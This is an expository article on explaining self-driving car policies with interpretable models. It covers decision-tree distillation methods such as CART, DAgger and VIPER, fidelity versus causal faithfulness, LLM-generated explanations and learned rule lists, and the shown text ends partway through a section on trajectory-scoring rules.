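# Explaining Self-Driving Policies with Interpretable Models: Methods, Fidelity and Causal Limits

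## What is being explained when a self-driving car's decision is explained?

Explaining a self-driving policy means giving a person a readable account of why an automated vehicle acts as it does. The policy is the function that maps the vehicle's situation to an action or a planned path. Today it is often a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers have tried to supply reasons in the form of decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no tests that end in an action), lists of if-then rules, logical formulas, human concepts such as "close to cyclist", and, more recently, text that the driving model generates.

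A safety investigation in the United States gives an idea of how many things such an account could be about. In December 2022 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began to look into robotaxis of the company Cruise that braked hard or stood still in the road for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case, lists 7,632 hard-braking events and ten crashes to which the cars contributed, four of them with injuries to a vulnerable road user. (The larger number is not a count of mistakes. The regulator selected events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate.)

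Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), which covers all 1,194 cars in its US fleet, describes a defect in which a car brakes when a vehicle or cyclist approaches quickly from behind, even if the road ahead is clear. The report gives three possible causes. The software may have mispredicted the path of the road user behind. The sensors may have lost precision because that road user was so close. Or the software may have reacted wrongly to an unrelated risk it perceived ahead. All three would look the same to a passenger. The remedy doesn't identify the cause either, because Cruise updated perception, prediction and planning together. Cruise disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and said it filed the recall to settle the matter.

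The question "why did it stop?" may be about perception. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that test drivers for the robotaxi company Zoox described abrupt braking for road debris that did not exist. If the software that chose to brake received debris in its input, braking may have been the right choice. In other cases, the object is real but the software misjudges it. Zoox told the regulator that a test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it in April 2024, and that four days later another test car wrongly predicted a collision as a motorcycle passed between lanes.

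The stop may also originate outside the planner. The Zoox drivers also reported "nogo" events, in which the whole autonomous system shuts down after an internal fault. Many vehicles also have a separate safety system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a backstop when a plan fails the check. When Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) tested explanations on a real car, its backup system, not the planner, made it stop for a cyclist, so even a good explanation of the planner would not have explained the stop.

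Someone who asks why the car braked may also want to know how it came to respond this way at all. Inspecting the moment of braking cannot answer that, because the network learned the response from its training data months earlier.

### The pipeline, and what happens when it merges

The traditional design makes some of these questions fairly easy to separate. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides the driving task into perception, planning and prediction, and control. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings (obstacles, signs, lane markings) and locates the vehicle. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a route through the road network, then a behaviour such as changing lane or giving way, then a trajectory, which is the path for the next few seconds with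 its timing. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake. Here, "planner" means the part that chooses the trajectory.

An engineer with a modular system can inspect what each stage passed to the next. If perception listed an obstacle where there was none, the engineer has found the cause of the mistake, or nearly found it. The drawbacks are that errors pass from one stage to the next and that each stage is optimized for its own target. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that developers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and that information the planner needed can be lost between modules.

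End-to-end driving is the response to this. In the narrow sense, it means a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, as in ALVINN, a system of the late 1980s, and later NVIDIA's PilotNet. The term now also covers designs such as the much-cited UniAD, which detects objects, tracks them and predicts their motion within one system trained to serve the final plan. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end if it is trained this way, even if it has internal structure. Such a system can display the objects it has detected, which helps somewhat in explaining its decisions, but the plan may also depend on other information that learned features carry to the planner.

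Tesla and Waymo have both faced this trade-off. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk that the company used to work with modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but gave them up because human values were so hard to write down as code (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Waymo has also moved to fewer and larger models but keeps its independent checking layer. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president of onboard software calls competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems a risk. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, but its technical point, that it is hard to understand how such a system reaches a decision, also appears in academic surveys.

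### How a policy is learned

At time t, the policy receives a state sₜ, which consists of camera images, the car's speed and the route, and outputs an action aₜ. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several forms of action, including a triple of steering, throttle and brake values, and a series of future waypoints (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. A deterministic policy is a function π with aₜ = π(sₜ), while a probabilistic policy gives a probability π(a | s) for each action in each state.

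Imitation learning fits π to recordings of an expert, usually a human driver. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses pairs (s, a\*) of a state and the expert's action in it. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss ℓ(π(s), a\*), which measures how far the network's action is from the expert's. The loss doesn't include the expert's reasons, so any feature that predicts the expert's action will lower it, whether or not the expert cared about that feature. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists further limits: demonstrations are costly and sometimes poor, they rarely include dangerous events, and a policy that drifts slightly from the expert's path reaches states the expert never visited, where its errors compound, a problem called covariate shift.

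Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a reward. The policy acts, usually in simulation, and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) at each step. Training changes π to increase the expected total E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers choose what to reward, such as progress along the route, and what to penalize, such as a collision. Guan and colleagues find that reinforcement learning has played a smaller part in end-to-end driving than imitation, and that it is most useful as an addition to imitation, for interacting with traffic and recovering from the policy's own errors. Knowing the reward partly explains why the car brakes, because braking avoided penalties in training. But it doesn't show which feature of the scene triggers the braking.

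### Three routes to an explanation

One approach leaves the network unchanged and fits a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to its decisions. Researchers run the policy in many situations, record its outputs, and train a surrogate such as a decision tree, which never drives the car itself, to reproduce them. The method needs only the policy's inputs and outputs, so it works on almost any system. Its weakness, as Kuznietsov and colleagues note, is that it is hard to quantify how faithfully the surrogate represents the original policy.

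Another approach is to replace the opaque model with a readable one that is interpretable by design. The model that makes the decisions is then its own explanation, but supplying it with meaningful features and manoeuvres takes a good deal of expert knowledge. Its readability also doesn't extend to how its inputs are produced. If a rule tests whether a pedestrian is ahead, but a neural network decides what counts as a pedestrian, only the rule can be inspected.

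The remaining approach takes the explanation from the network itself. A method may read human concepts out of the network's internal state, as Kenny and colleagues did in work published in *Nature* in September 2026, according to *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026). Or the network may produce the explanation as an extra output. A driving vision-language-action model (VLA), for example, takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. The text may not give the reason for the trajectory. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system explainable if its output comes with an explanation as a second output, but they add that this explanation may not reflect the causal chain behind the first output.

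The systematic review by Kuznietsov and colleagues divides the literature slightly differently. They searched three databases in September 2023. Broad queries returned thousands of papers, while narrower ones, on safety or trust and on a particular part of the driving system, left 256 candidates on methods and 17 on general frameworks. Screening reduced these to 84. This sample fairly represents the core of the field at the time, but it excludes work with no stated interest in safety or trust, and most driving VLAs came later. The review sorts the papers by five uses of explanation. Interpretable design and interpretable surrogate models are the first two routes above, and "auxiliary explanations", in which a network outputs intermediate information about its workings, are close to the third. In interpretable monitoring, a readable model runs beside the opaque one and checks its safety during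 the drive. In interpretable validation, which only five of the papers cover, readable algorithms control the other agents in a test. Monitoring and validation can make a car safer without explaining any of its decisions.

Earlier surveys describe a different stage of the technology. The most detailed, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021), covers camera-based networks trained by behaviour cloning. It divides methods mainly into those that explain a decision after the fact and those that are interpretable by design. Kuznietsov and colleagues credit Omeiza and co-workers with the first notable survey of the field, but criticise it because its search cannot be repeated.

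### One decision or the whole policy, plausible or faithful

A local explanation concerns one decision, for example that the car braked at a junction because of a van. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for example as a tree that covers every situation in some stated range. Passengers mostly want local explanations. A court may want both, as Zablocki and colleagues note, since liability for a crash can depend on both the single event and the general logic of the system. Neither kind can replace the other, because a tree that agrees with the policy in 98 of 100 situations may be wrong about the two that ended in a crash, and a correct explanation of one stop does not show what the car will do at the next junction. Kuznietsov and colleagues class surrogates as global, but a surrogate can also be local. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small model to the network's behaviour around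 a single input.

The other distinction is between an explanation that sounds right and one that is right. Suppose a car stops at a red light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb, and the display reads "stopping for pedestrian". Most passengers would accept that. But if the car would have stopped without the pedestrian there, the explanation is plausible but false. Zablocki and colleagues warn that developers may select and tune after-the-fact explanations to be persuasive. Kuznietsov and colleagues distinguish a related property, justifiability. A decision is justifiable when one can show why it was good without showing how the system computed it. Stopping near a pedestrian is easy to justify, which is partly why the false explanation is so easy to believe.

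The literature often conflates fidelity with causal faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely an explanation or surrogate matches the policy's behaviour in specified situations, for example as the percentage of decisions on which the two agree. An explanation is causally faithful if the factors it cites actually contribute to producing the decision. (Zablocki and colleagues use "fidelity" for something nearer to causal faithfulness.) A surrogate can have very high fidelity without being causally faithful. Methods that rank input features by importance can also lack causal faithfulness, since Kuznietsov and colleagues note that one can often alter a supposedly important feature without changing the output.

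### Three levels of causal question

Describing causal faithfulness requires more exact terms, usually those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He distinguishes association (what goes together), intervention (what happens when someone changes something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different).

In an invented example, a car approaches the same junction many times, and on 20% of the approaches a traffic cone stands at the roadside. There is a stopped lorry on 90% of the approaches with a cone and on 10% of those without. The car's policy brakes whenever there is a stopped lorry and ignores cones, but the observer doesn't know this.

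In the logs, P(brake | cone) = 0.9 and P(brake | no cone) = 0.1, which is a strong association. Anyone with only these logs and no record of lorries would conclude that cones cause the car to brake.

Suppose someone now places or removes the cones by hand and leaves the lorries as they are. The notation do(cone) means that a person has set the value rather than observed it. With a cone on every approach, P(brake | do(cone)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, which is the overall share of approaches with a lorry. With every cone removed, P(brake | do(no cone)) is also 0.26. Placing or removing the cones does not change the probability of braking, so the cone does not contribute to the braking.

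The counterfactual question is about a single occasion. Yesterday there was a cone and the car braked, and we want to know whether it would have braked without the cone. The probability that it would have is P(brake_no cone | cone, brake), where the subscript marks the imagined change and the terms after the bar are what really happened. This probability is 1, because the car braked, so a lorry was there, and the lorry would still have been there without the cone. The three questions about the cone therefore have different answers, 0.9, 0.26 and 1, and "the car stopped because of the cone" is wrong even though the first number seems to support it.

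The logs alone therefore cannot show whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, which is one of the questions Zablocki and colleagues list as ones an explanation should be able to answer. This is easier to test with a neural network than with a human driver because the network can be run again. An engineer who has stored everything the network received can edit the cone out of the images and compare the two outputs. The edit is difficult because it has to remove only the cone, without producing an image unlike anything the network saw in training. A cruder method with a real car is to remove the cone itself, as Kenny and colleagues did when their test vehicle stopped at one.

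## How is a decision tree extracted from an existing driving policy?

To extract a decision tree from a driving policy, researchers need records of what the policy does, features for the tree to test (such as the gap to the vehicle ahead), and an algorithm that chooses the tests. Every path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds an action.

### Growing a tree and cutting it back

Most studies use CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm that Leo Breiman and co-workers published in 1984. CART starts with all the records in one group, the root of the tree. It tries splitting the group on every feature at every useful threshold and measures how mixed the actions are in the two resulting groups. It keeps the split that leaves them least mixed, then repeats this within each group until a group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. Each final group, or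 leaf, takes the most common action among its records, or the average if actions are continuous, such as steering angles.

Impurity measures how mixed the actions in a group are. The usual measure, Gini impurity, is the probability that two random draws from the group have different actions. If a car brakes in five of ten records and accelerates in the other five, the impurity is 0.5. The test "gap under 10 metres" sends four of the braking records one way and the remaining six records the other way. The group of four has an impurity of 0, and the group of six, which includes one braking record, has an impurity of 0.28. The average weighted by group size is 0.17, so this test lowers the impurity by 0.33. CART repeats this calculation for every possible test and picks the one that lowers impurity the most.

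The procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best test at each step and never revisits that choice. It can therefore miss two tests that are informative only in combination, and the resulting tree may be larger than necessary.

Growing a tree until every leaf is pure also makes its last tests fit accidents in the data. Pruning shrinks the tree by replacing branches with single leaves. CART's method, minimal cost-complexity pruning, compares the training errors a branch prevents with the leaves it adds. For example, a five-leaf branch that prevents eight errors, compared with a single leaf, prevents two for each of its four extra leaves. A three-leaf branch that prevents two errors prevents only one per extra leaf, so CART prunes it first. Repeating this produces a sequence of smaller trees, down to the root alone, from which a researcher can choose a compromise between accuracy and size.

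### Traffic agents seen from outside

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, applied this to vehicles in a traffic simulator. They assumed an observer who can see the full traffic state and every vehicle's action, but not how the controller works. They also assumed that the controller first reduces the state s to a few features, x = φ(s), and then chooses an action π(x). Both functions were unknown, so they had to guess the features as well as fit the tree.

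The researchers wrote eight elementary operations and generated features by nesting up to six of them, rather than choosing the features by hand. One operation returns the position of a vehicle or junction, and another returns the speed of a vehicle. Three find the next junction ahead, the next vehicle ahead and the next vehicle behind. One switches between the two points on the track that make up a junction, one computes the separation between two positions, and one subtracts one speed or separation from another. For example, taking the next junction, switching to its other point, finding the vehicle behind that point and computing the separation gives the distance between the junction and the nearest car on the other road. This process produced 308 candidate features, most of them useless for predicting the action, and CART had to select among them.

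The vehicles had five levels of acceleration. With ordered actions like these some confusions are worse than others, which Gini impurity ignores. Bewley and colleagues replaced it with

I(n) = Σₐ Σₐ′ Pₙ(a) · Pₙ(a′) · ℓ(a, a′)

where Pₙ(a) is the share of records at node n with action a, the sums run over all pairs of actions, and the loss ℓ(a, a′) is the distance |a − a′|. Take three actions, −1 for braking, 0 for holding speed and +1 for accelerating. A node split evenly between −1 and +1 has two mixed pairs, each contributing 0.5 × 0.5 × 2, so its impurity is 1. For a node split evenly between 0 and +1, each mixed pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 and the impurity is 0.5. Gini impurity is the special case in which every confusion has a loss of 1, and it gives 0.5 for both nodes. With the new measure, CART gains more by separating braking from accelerating than by separating two neighbouring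 levels.

The researchers extracted trees from two controllers they had written themselves. The first was a set of rules on six features, such as the vehicle's speed and its distance to the next junction. It was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves, so a learned tree could match it exactly. The second kept some of those rules but took more of the nearby vehicles into account and added a proportional feedback controller, which adjusts the action in proportion to an error. No finite tree can reproduce that exactly, because a tree's output changes in steps. Scikit-learn's guide *Decision Trees* describes a tree as a piecewise constant approximation for this reason.

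Eleven vehicles at a time drove on five track layouts. After the researchers balanced the actions, the training set held 125,000 samples. For each controller, they evaluated the unpruned tree and five pruned ones. On held-out data, even the smallest trees chose the controller's action more than 90% of the time on average, and the second-smallest more than 95%. Accuracy for the second controller levelled off near 97.5%, as expected for a controller that is not itself a tree. Trees given only the six correct features, instead of all 308, were more accurate by less than 0.25%, except at the heavier pruning levels.

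The researchers then let the trees drive for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 time steps and measured the mean time between failures, counting both collisions and traffic standstills. Down to the fourth of the five pruning levels, the trees averaged only one or two failures for the first controller and three or four for the second. An error rate of 2.5% would mean about 25 wrong choices per vehicle in a full episode, so most of the errors must have been harmless. Medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest ones. Bewley and colleagues suggest that fewer leaves make motion smoother, but with so few failures the difference could also be due to chance.

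In one comparison, the tree received features that might seem natural to someone who doesn't know the domain: the distance, angle, velocity and heading of nearby vehicles as seen from the car. These features don't describe junctions, and the tree was less accurate and could not drive acceptably. In another comparison, the tree had the right features but was trained only on data from the smallest track. It did poorly on the other layouts, while a tree trained on data from the largest track transferred well. A tree's performance is limited by its features and by the situations in its data, and testing it on more data of the same kind may not reveal either limit.

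Because the controllers were hand-written, the features they used were known. Nobody knows in advance which features a neural network uses, and among hundreds of overlapping candidates CART may select one that only correlates with what the policy responds to. Bewley and colleagues left learned policies to later work.

### Why copying from logs drifts

Training a tree on a log is a form of behaviour cloning, so covariate shift affects the tree too once it drives. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes in an episode of T steps. The bound is quadratic in T because the first mistake can happen at any step and can lead to more mistakes at every step after it. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, isolated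 errors would average 0.1 per episode, but the worst case is 10.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first round is ordinary copying, in which the expert drives and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions. In the next round, the learner drives, and the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then trains again on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the researchers keep the version that does best in validation.

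Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game where the kart can fall off the track. A human supplied the correct steering, and the learner was a simple linear controller, though DAgger works with any kind of learner. With ordinary copying, more laps of data did not reduce the number of falls, because the expert's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the controller trained by ordinary copying often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its training data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

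Labelling states with actions is tedious for a human driver but takes almost no effort when the expert is a neural network, because the researcher can put each state into the network and read off the action. DAgger is therefore well suited to extracting trees, provided there is a simulator in which the tree can drive and make mistakes.

The guarantee is weaker when a single mistake is disastrous. DAgger's bound on the extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error on the states the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If one error ruins the rest of the episode, u grows with T and the bound is no better than for plain copying.

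### VIPER: weighting the states that matter

Driving has many moments of that kind. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address them with VIPER, which adds information about consequences to DAgger. It uses two quantities from reinforcement learning. V(s) is the total future reward to expect if the original policy, here the teacher, acts from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the same total if the first action is a and the teacher acts after that. The algorithm has five steps:

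1. Run the current policy, which is the teacher in the first round and the latest tree afterwards, and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the data.
3. Give each state the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the loss from taking the worst possible action there.
4. Draw a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and grow a tree on it with CART.
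5. Repeat, and return the best tree of all the rounds.

Suppose the car is close behind a stopped lorry and V is −1. The worst action ends in a crash and has a Q of −101, so the weight is 100. On an empty road with the same V, the worst action might only waste a little time and have a Q of −2, giving a weight of 1. The first state will appear 100 times as often in the new training set, so getting it wrong reduces purity far more, without any change to CART itself.

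The reason for using these quantities is a short lemma. Let J(π) be the expected cost of a policy over an episode, that is, its total reward with the sign reversed, and let π\* be the teacher. Define ℓ(π) as the average of V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) over the T steps of an episode, in the states that π itself reaches. Then

T · ℓ(π) = J(π) − J(π\*)

The student's total shortfall relative to the teacher is the sum of the expected reward lost through each of its choices. The proof starts by writing Q(s, π(s)) as the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state. In the sum over an episode, each such V cancels against the V at the following step, leaving the teacher's expected total reward from the start minus the student's.

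How often a student policy agrees with its teacher does not reliably indicate how well it performs. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which one student disagrees with the teacher at a single step and earns no reward, while another disagrees at almost every step and earns nearly the full reward.

The lemma holds for any policy, including trees. The guarantee that training will find a good policy requires a convex loss, which trees do not have, so VIPER is a heuristic in that respect. Its weight is also cruder than the lemma, because it uses the worst action in a state rather than the one the tree will choose.

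The weighting makes trees much smaller. For the video game *Pong*, with seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Harder control problems still need big trees. On a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

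Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees because software can prove things about them. In a simplified *Pong*, a 31-node tree and the network it came from both had perfect scores over 50 trial games. But the checking software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and may miss the ball, a fault the network did not have. A tree used to explain a network can therefore match its score yet behave differently, and what is proved about the tree may not hold for the network.

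VIPER also needs Q-values, which many driving policies lack because they were trained by imitation. When only action probabilities are available, Bastani and colleagues use log π\*(s, a) in place of Q, assuming that the teacher policy's probabilities reflect expected reward. This is reasonable for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but one cloned from human drivers may give an action low probability only because people rarely take it, whether or not it is dangerous.

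### When the tree drives well but describes badly

The additional states in DAgger and VIPER help the tree to drive. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) object that some of these states shape the tree even though the teacher may never meet them. If the aim is to describe the teacher, the tree then uses some of its limited nodes on irrelevant situations, and it matters which states are used to measure fidelity. Their method, Dpic, uses only the teacher's own episodes. Its loss depends on how bad the tree's chosen action is, so a slightly wrong action counts for less than a terrible one.

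In *Pong*, with trees of limited size, Dpic scored about as well as VIPER. The distance between the distributions of states visited by the tree and by the teacher was 0.09 for Dpic and 0.34 for VIPER. VIPER without the extra states matched the teacher's actions as well as the full version did, but scored −7.6 instead of 21.

Li and colleagues also tested these methods in a self-driving simulator, in which a car with 64 forward laser beams has to reach its destination among pedestrians who walk at random. The neural teacher had an average return of 16.6, the best Dpic tree 16.0, VIPER without extra states 15.6 and plain copying 15.4. The returns varied by six or more from run to run, so this ranking is weak evidence of which method is better. The researchers also compared which beams mattered most in each tree. They judged Dpic's emphasis on obstacles straight ahead more plausible than the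 scattered pattern from plain copying, but did not test whether the network relies on the same beams.

A student can also differ from its teacher by performing better. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks for ten control tasks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. In most tasks the scores were similar, but in one moon-landing task the tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. This is welcome if the goal is a good controller, but it means the tree must describe the teacher inaccurately in some situations.

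### How large is too large?

Even a tree with 1,024 leaves is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees of depth 15, with about 1,800 internal nodes for each agent, as an interpretable audit trail. A reader can trace a single decision through at most 15 tests, which is useful after an incident, but cannot survey the whole policy.

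Ringer and Tokic tried to shrink their trees after distillation. Their most successful method counts how often each node is visited while the tree runs, removes the least-visited ones, runs the tree again and undoes the cut if the reward has fallen too far. In most tasks the reward held up at first as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply. But in a moon-landing task with continuous controls, the tree had 90% of the teacher's score with 1,024 leaves, 52% with 121, and 78% with 32, with a large spread between runs. The reward check is needed because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. In driving, these would include the nodes that handle emergencies, and a check on average reward may miss a branch that matters once in ten thousand trips. Ringer and Tokic also concede that the number of leaves is an imperfect measure of readability, since a large tree with familiar features may be easier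 to follow than a small one with obscure features.

Continuous actions make the problem worse, because a tree with constant leaves approximates a smooth steering response in discrete steps. *ORCAID* (2026) tests weighted sums of several features and gives each leaf a linear formula for every action dimension. It then merges regions and simplifies their conditions to obtain rules. Fewer leaves can then cover the same behaviour, but a test such as "0.6 × speed − 0.2 × gap > 3" is harder to understand than "gap under 10 metres".

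### Adding consequences: TripleTree

A tree of actions predicts only what a policy does in each region of its state space. In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) build a tree whose leaves also predict the value (the expected future reward) and the change in the state by the next time step. To choose a test, the algorithm adds up the reductions in impurity for the three quantities, using weights that the user sets. Each leaf also records how often the agent moves from it to every other leaf, so one can trace the agent's likely path from leaf to leaf.

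The first example is a vehicle on a straight road with a wall at each end, which can accelerate slightly to the left or right. Its state consists only of a position and a speed, so every leaf of the tree is a rectangle on a chart. In one state, the explanation for accelerating to the right is that the position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and the speed is between 0.021 and 0.045, which are the edges of the rectangle. The tree also yields a counterfactual, the smallest change that leads to a leaf with the other action. Here, the vehicle would accelerate to the left if its speed were at least 0.045. This counterfactual describes the tree, and the original policy may not switch at the same speed. Running the policy on both sides of the threshold is an easy way to check, and an explanation of this kind is of little use until somebody does this.

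On a moon-landing task whose state consists of eight numbers, a tree with 450 leaves revealed an asymmetry in the neural agent's behavior that a score would not have shown. Although the task is symmetric, the agent took a wider route when it came in from the right, sometimes missed the landing zone and then had to shuffle into place on the ground.

### Several agents at once

In traffic, the right action often depends on what other vehicles will do, as when two cars meet at a merge. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to groups of agents. The paper's simpler algorithm, IVIPER, extracts one tree at a time while the remaining agents keep their neural policies. Each tree is therefore suited to neural partners, but may not work well with other trees. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, adding one level to each in turn. Before adding each test, it predicts what the other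 agents' finished trees would do and discards situations in which too few of them would act correctly, on the reasoning that one agent's good choice is of little use if its partners fail. When weighting states, it averages over the other agents' possible actions.

Milani and colleagues tested IVIPER and MAVIPER in three simple non-driving games with moving dots, limiting the trees to a depth of six. In one game, two defenders have to cover two targets so that an adversary cannot tell which is the real one. Against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded 33% of the time and MAVIPER's 77%. The trees show that MAVIPER did better because each of its defenders mostly used the position of a different target, while both IVIPER defenders used the position of the real one.

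MAVIPER's trees describe the neural agents less faithfully because the algorithm discards some situations and doesn't train the trees to match the agents in them. This suits its purpose, since Milani and colleagues intend the trees to replace the networks as controllers.

### Putting a path into words

Even a short path of numerical tests is hard for a passenger to follow. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) turn such a path into ordinary language. They distil the policy into a tree with DAgger, take the path that leads to the action in question, and put it into a language model's prompt with a description of the task and some examples. The language model then writes the explanation.

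The main test used a simulated rescue team, in which a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. Some of the agents explored every room before clearing anything. In situations that fitted either strategy, GPT-4's explanations named the right one in 90% of 20 cases when the prompt contained the path through the decision tree. Without the path, they named it in 0%, even when the prompt contained examples of the agent's past behaviour, because they described what a rescuer would normally do. The path also reduced the number of invented details. It helped less with predicting the next action when the agent was about to complete a goal, since a path covers only the current decision.

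In a study, 29 participants predicted the agent's next move better with these explanations than with no explanation or a bare template of the path, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. But they could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented details. Some even liked explanations they knew did not fit the agent's strategy, because they thought the explanations might fit a different strategy.

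The tree may misdescribe the policy, and the language model may then misdescribe the tree. If the path contains only "gap under 12 metres" and "closing speed above 3 metres per second", the sentence "the car braked because the driver ahead stopped suddenly" adds an event that the tree doesn't test for. Comparing the sentence with the path can catch this error, but it doesn't show whether the path matches the network. Language models newer than GPT-4 may invent less, but that would reduce only the errors in describing the tree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations aren't guaranteed to reflect the policy's actual decision process. Their method also needs structured inputs, so for a policy that drives from camera images, someone must first supply named features for the tree to test.

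## What has been explained with rule lists and other learned rules?

A rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides. A small one for a car might be:

1. If the traffic light ahead is red, brake.
2. Otherwise, if the gap to the vehicle ahead is under 10 metres, brake.
3. Otherwise, if the speed is below the limit, accelerate.
4. Otherwise, hold the speed.

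This is a decision tree in which each test has a leaf on one side and the rest of the tree on the other. The root tests for a red light. Its "yes" branch ends in the leaf "brake", and its "no" branch leads to the test of the gap. *Fairwashing* (2019), a paper on explanations that rationalize a model's decisions, compares the shape to a comb.

Rule lists are easy to misread because each rule applies only when the conditions of all earlier rules have failed. Read alone, rule 3 would have the car accelerate whenever it is below the speed limit, even towards a red light. Its full condition is that the light is not red, the gap is at least 10 metres and the speed is below the limit. In a longer list, rule 20 depends on nineteen earlier conditions that do not appear in its text. Moving a rule also changes what the later ones cover. If rules 2 and 3 swapped places, a car below the speed limit would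 accelerate even with a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead.

Rule lists can be compact because one condition may combine several tests, such as "gap under 10 metres and road wet". *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites a 1987 result that if each condition may combine up to k tests, rule lists can express everything that trees of depth k can, and more. They can express everything such a tree can because each path through the tree can become one rule.

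### Learning a list from data

CART is greedy, but CORELS, the algorithm in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), searches for the best complete list. It starts from a stock of candidate rules mined from the data and minimizes

error + λ × (number of rules)

where the error is the share of records that the list gets wrong. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the records to earn its place. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS discards the beginning of a list as soon as it can show that no continuation would beat the best list found so far.

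Each rule in a falling rule list gives the probability of some outcome, such as braking. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2017) defines these lists by inequalities that keep the probabilities from rising further down the list. Someone who wants to know when a car is most likely to brake therefore needs to read only the first few rules. Bayesian rule lists, a related method, assign a probability to each possible list, with a prior that favours short ones.

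Researchers could train any of these methods on the records of states and actions they use to grow decision trees, after dividing distances and speeds into ranges. There is little sign that anyone has done this. A search of the preprint server arXiv for the three methods in driving returned four papers on the methods in general and none on vehicles or traffic. This was only one search, so such work may well exist elsewhere.

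A list that copied a driving policy's decisions would not necessarily show how the policy makes them. The CORELS paper states that its models are "predictive only" and not causal. *Fairwashing* describes how to produce alternative lists by finding the best one, forbidding one of its conditions and searching again. If two lists with different conditions match a policy's decisions about equally well, the match cannot show which conditions the policy uses.

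### Rules for choosing a trajectory

The closest thing to a rule list in driving is a set of learned rules for choosing between trajectories. Many planners propose several trajectories, score each one and follow the best. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learned the scoring rules from recordings of human drivers in the nuPlan dataset.

The rules consist of predicates, functions that check one property of a trajectory or its surroundings and return a number between −1 and 1. Positive means true, negative means false, and the size of the number indicates confidence. The predicate for comfort has a threshold for acceleration in each of four directions. It calculates how far the trajectory stays under each threshold, takes the smallest margin and applies the function tanh to bring it into the range. If a trajectory exceeds the leftward threshold by 0.3 and stays under the others,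 the smallest margin is −0.3 and the result is tanh(−0.3), about −0.29, which means "not comfortable" with low confidence. Xiong and colleagues designed 63 predicates for conditions and 20 for actions, with some help from a language model, and checked them by hand.

The logical operators then become arithmetic operations. AND takes the smaller of two values, OR takes the larger, and NOT reverses the sign. Two other operators deal with time. G ("globally") takes the lowest value over the whole sequence, so it is positive only if the property always holds. F ("finally") takes the highest value, so it is positive if the property holds at least once.

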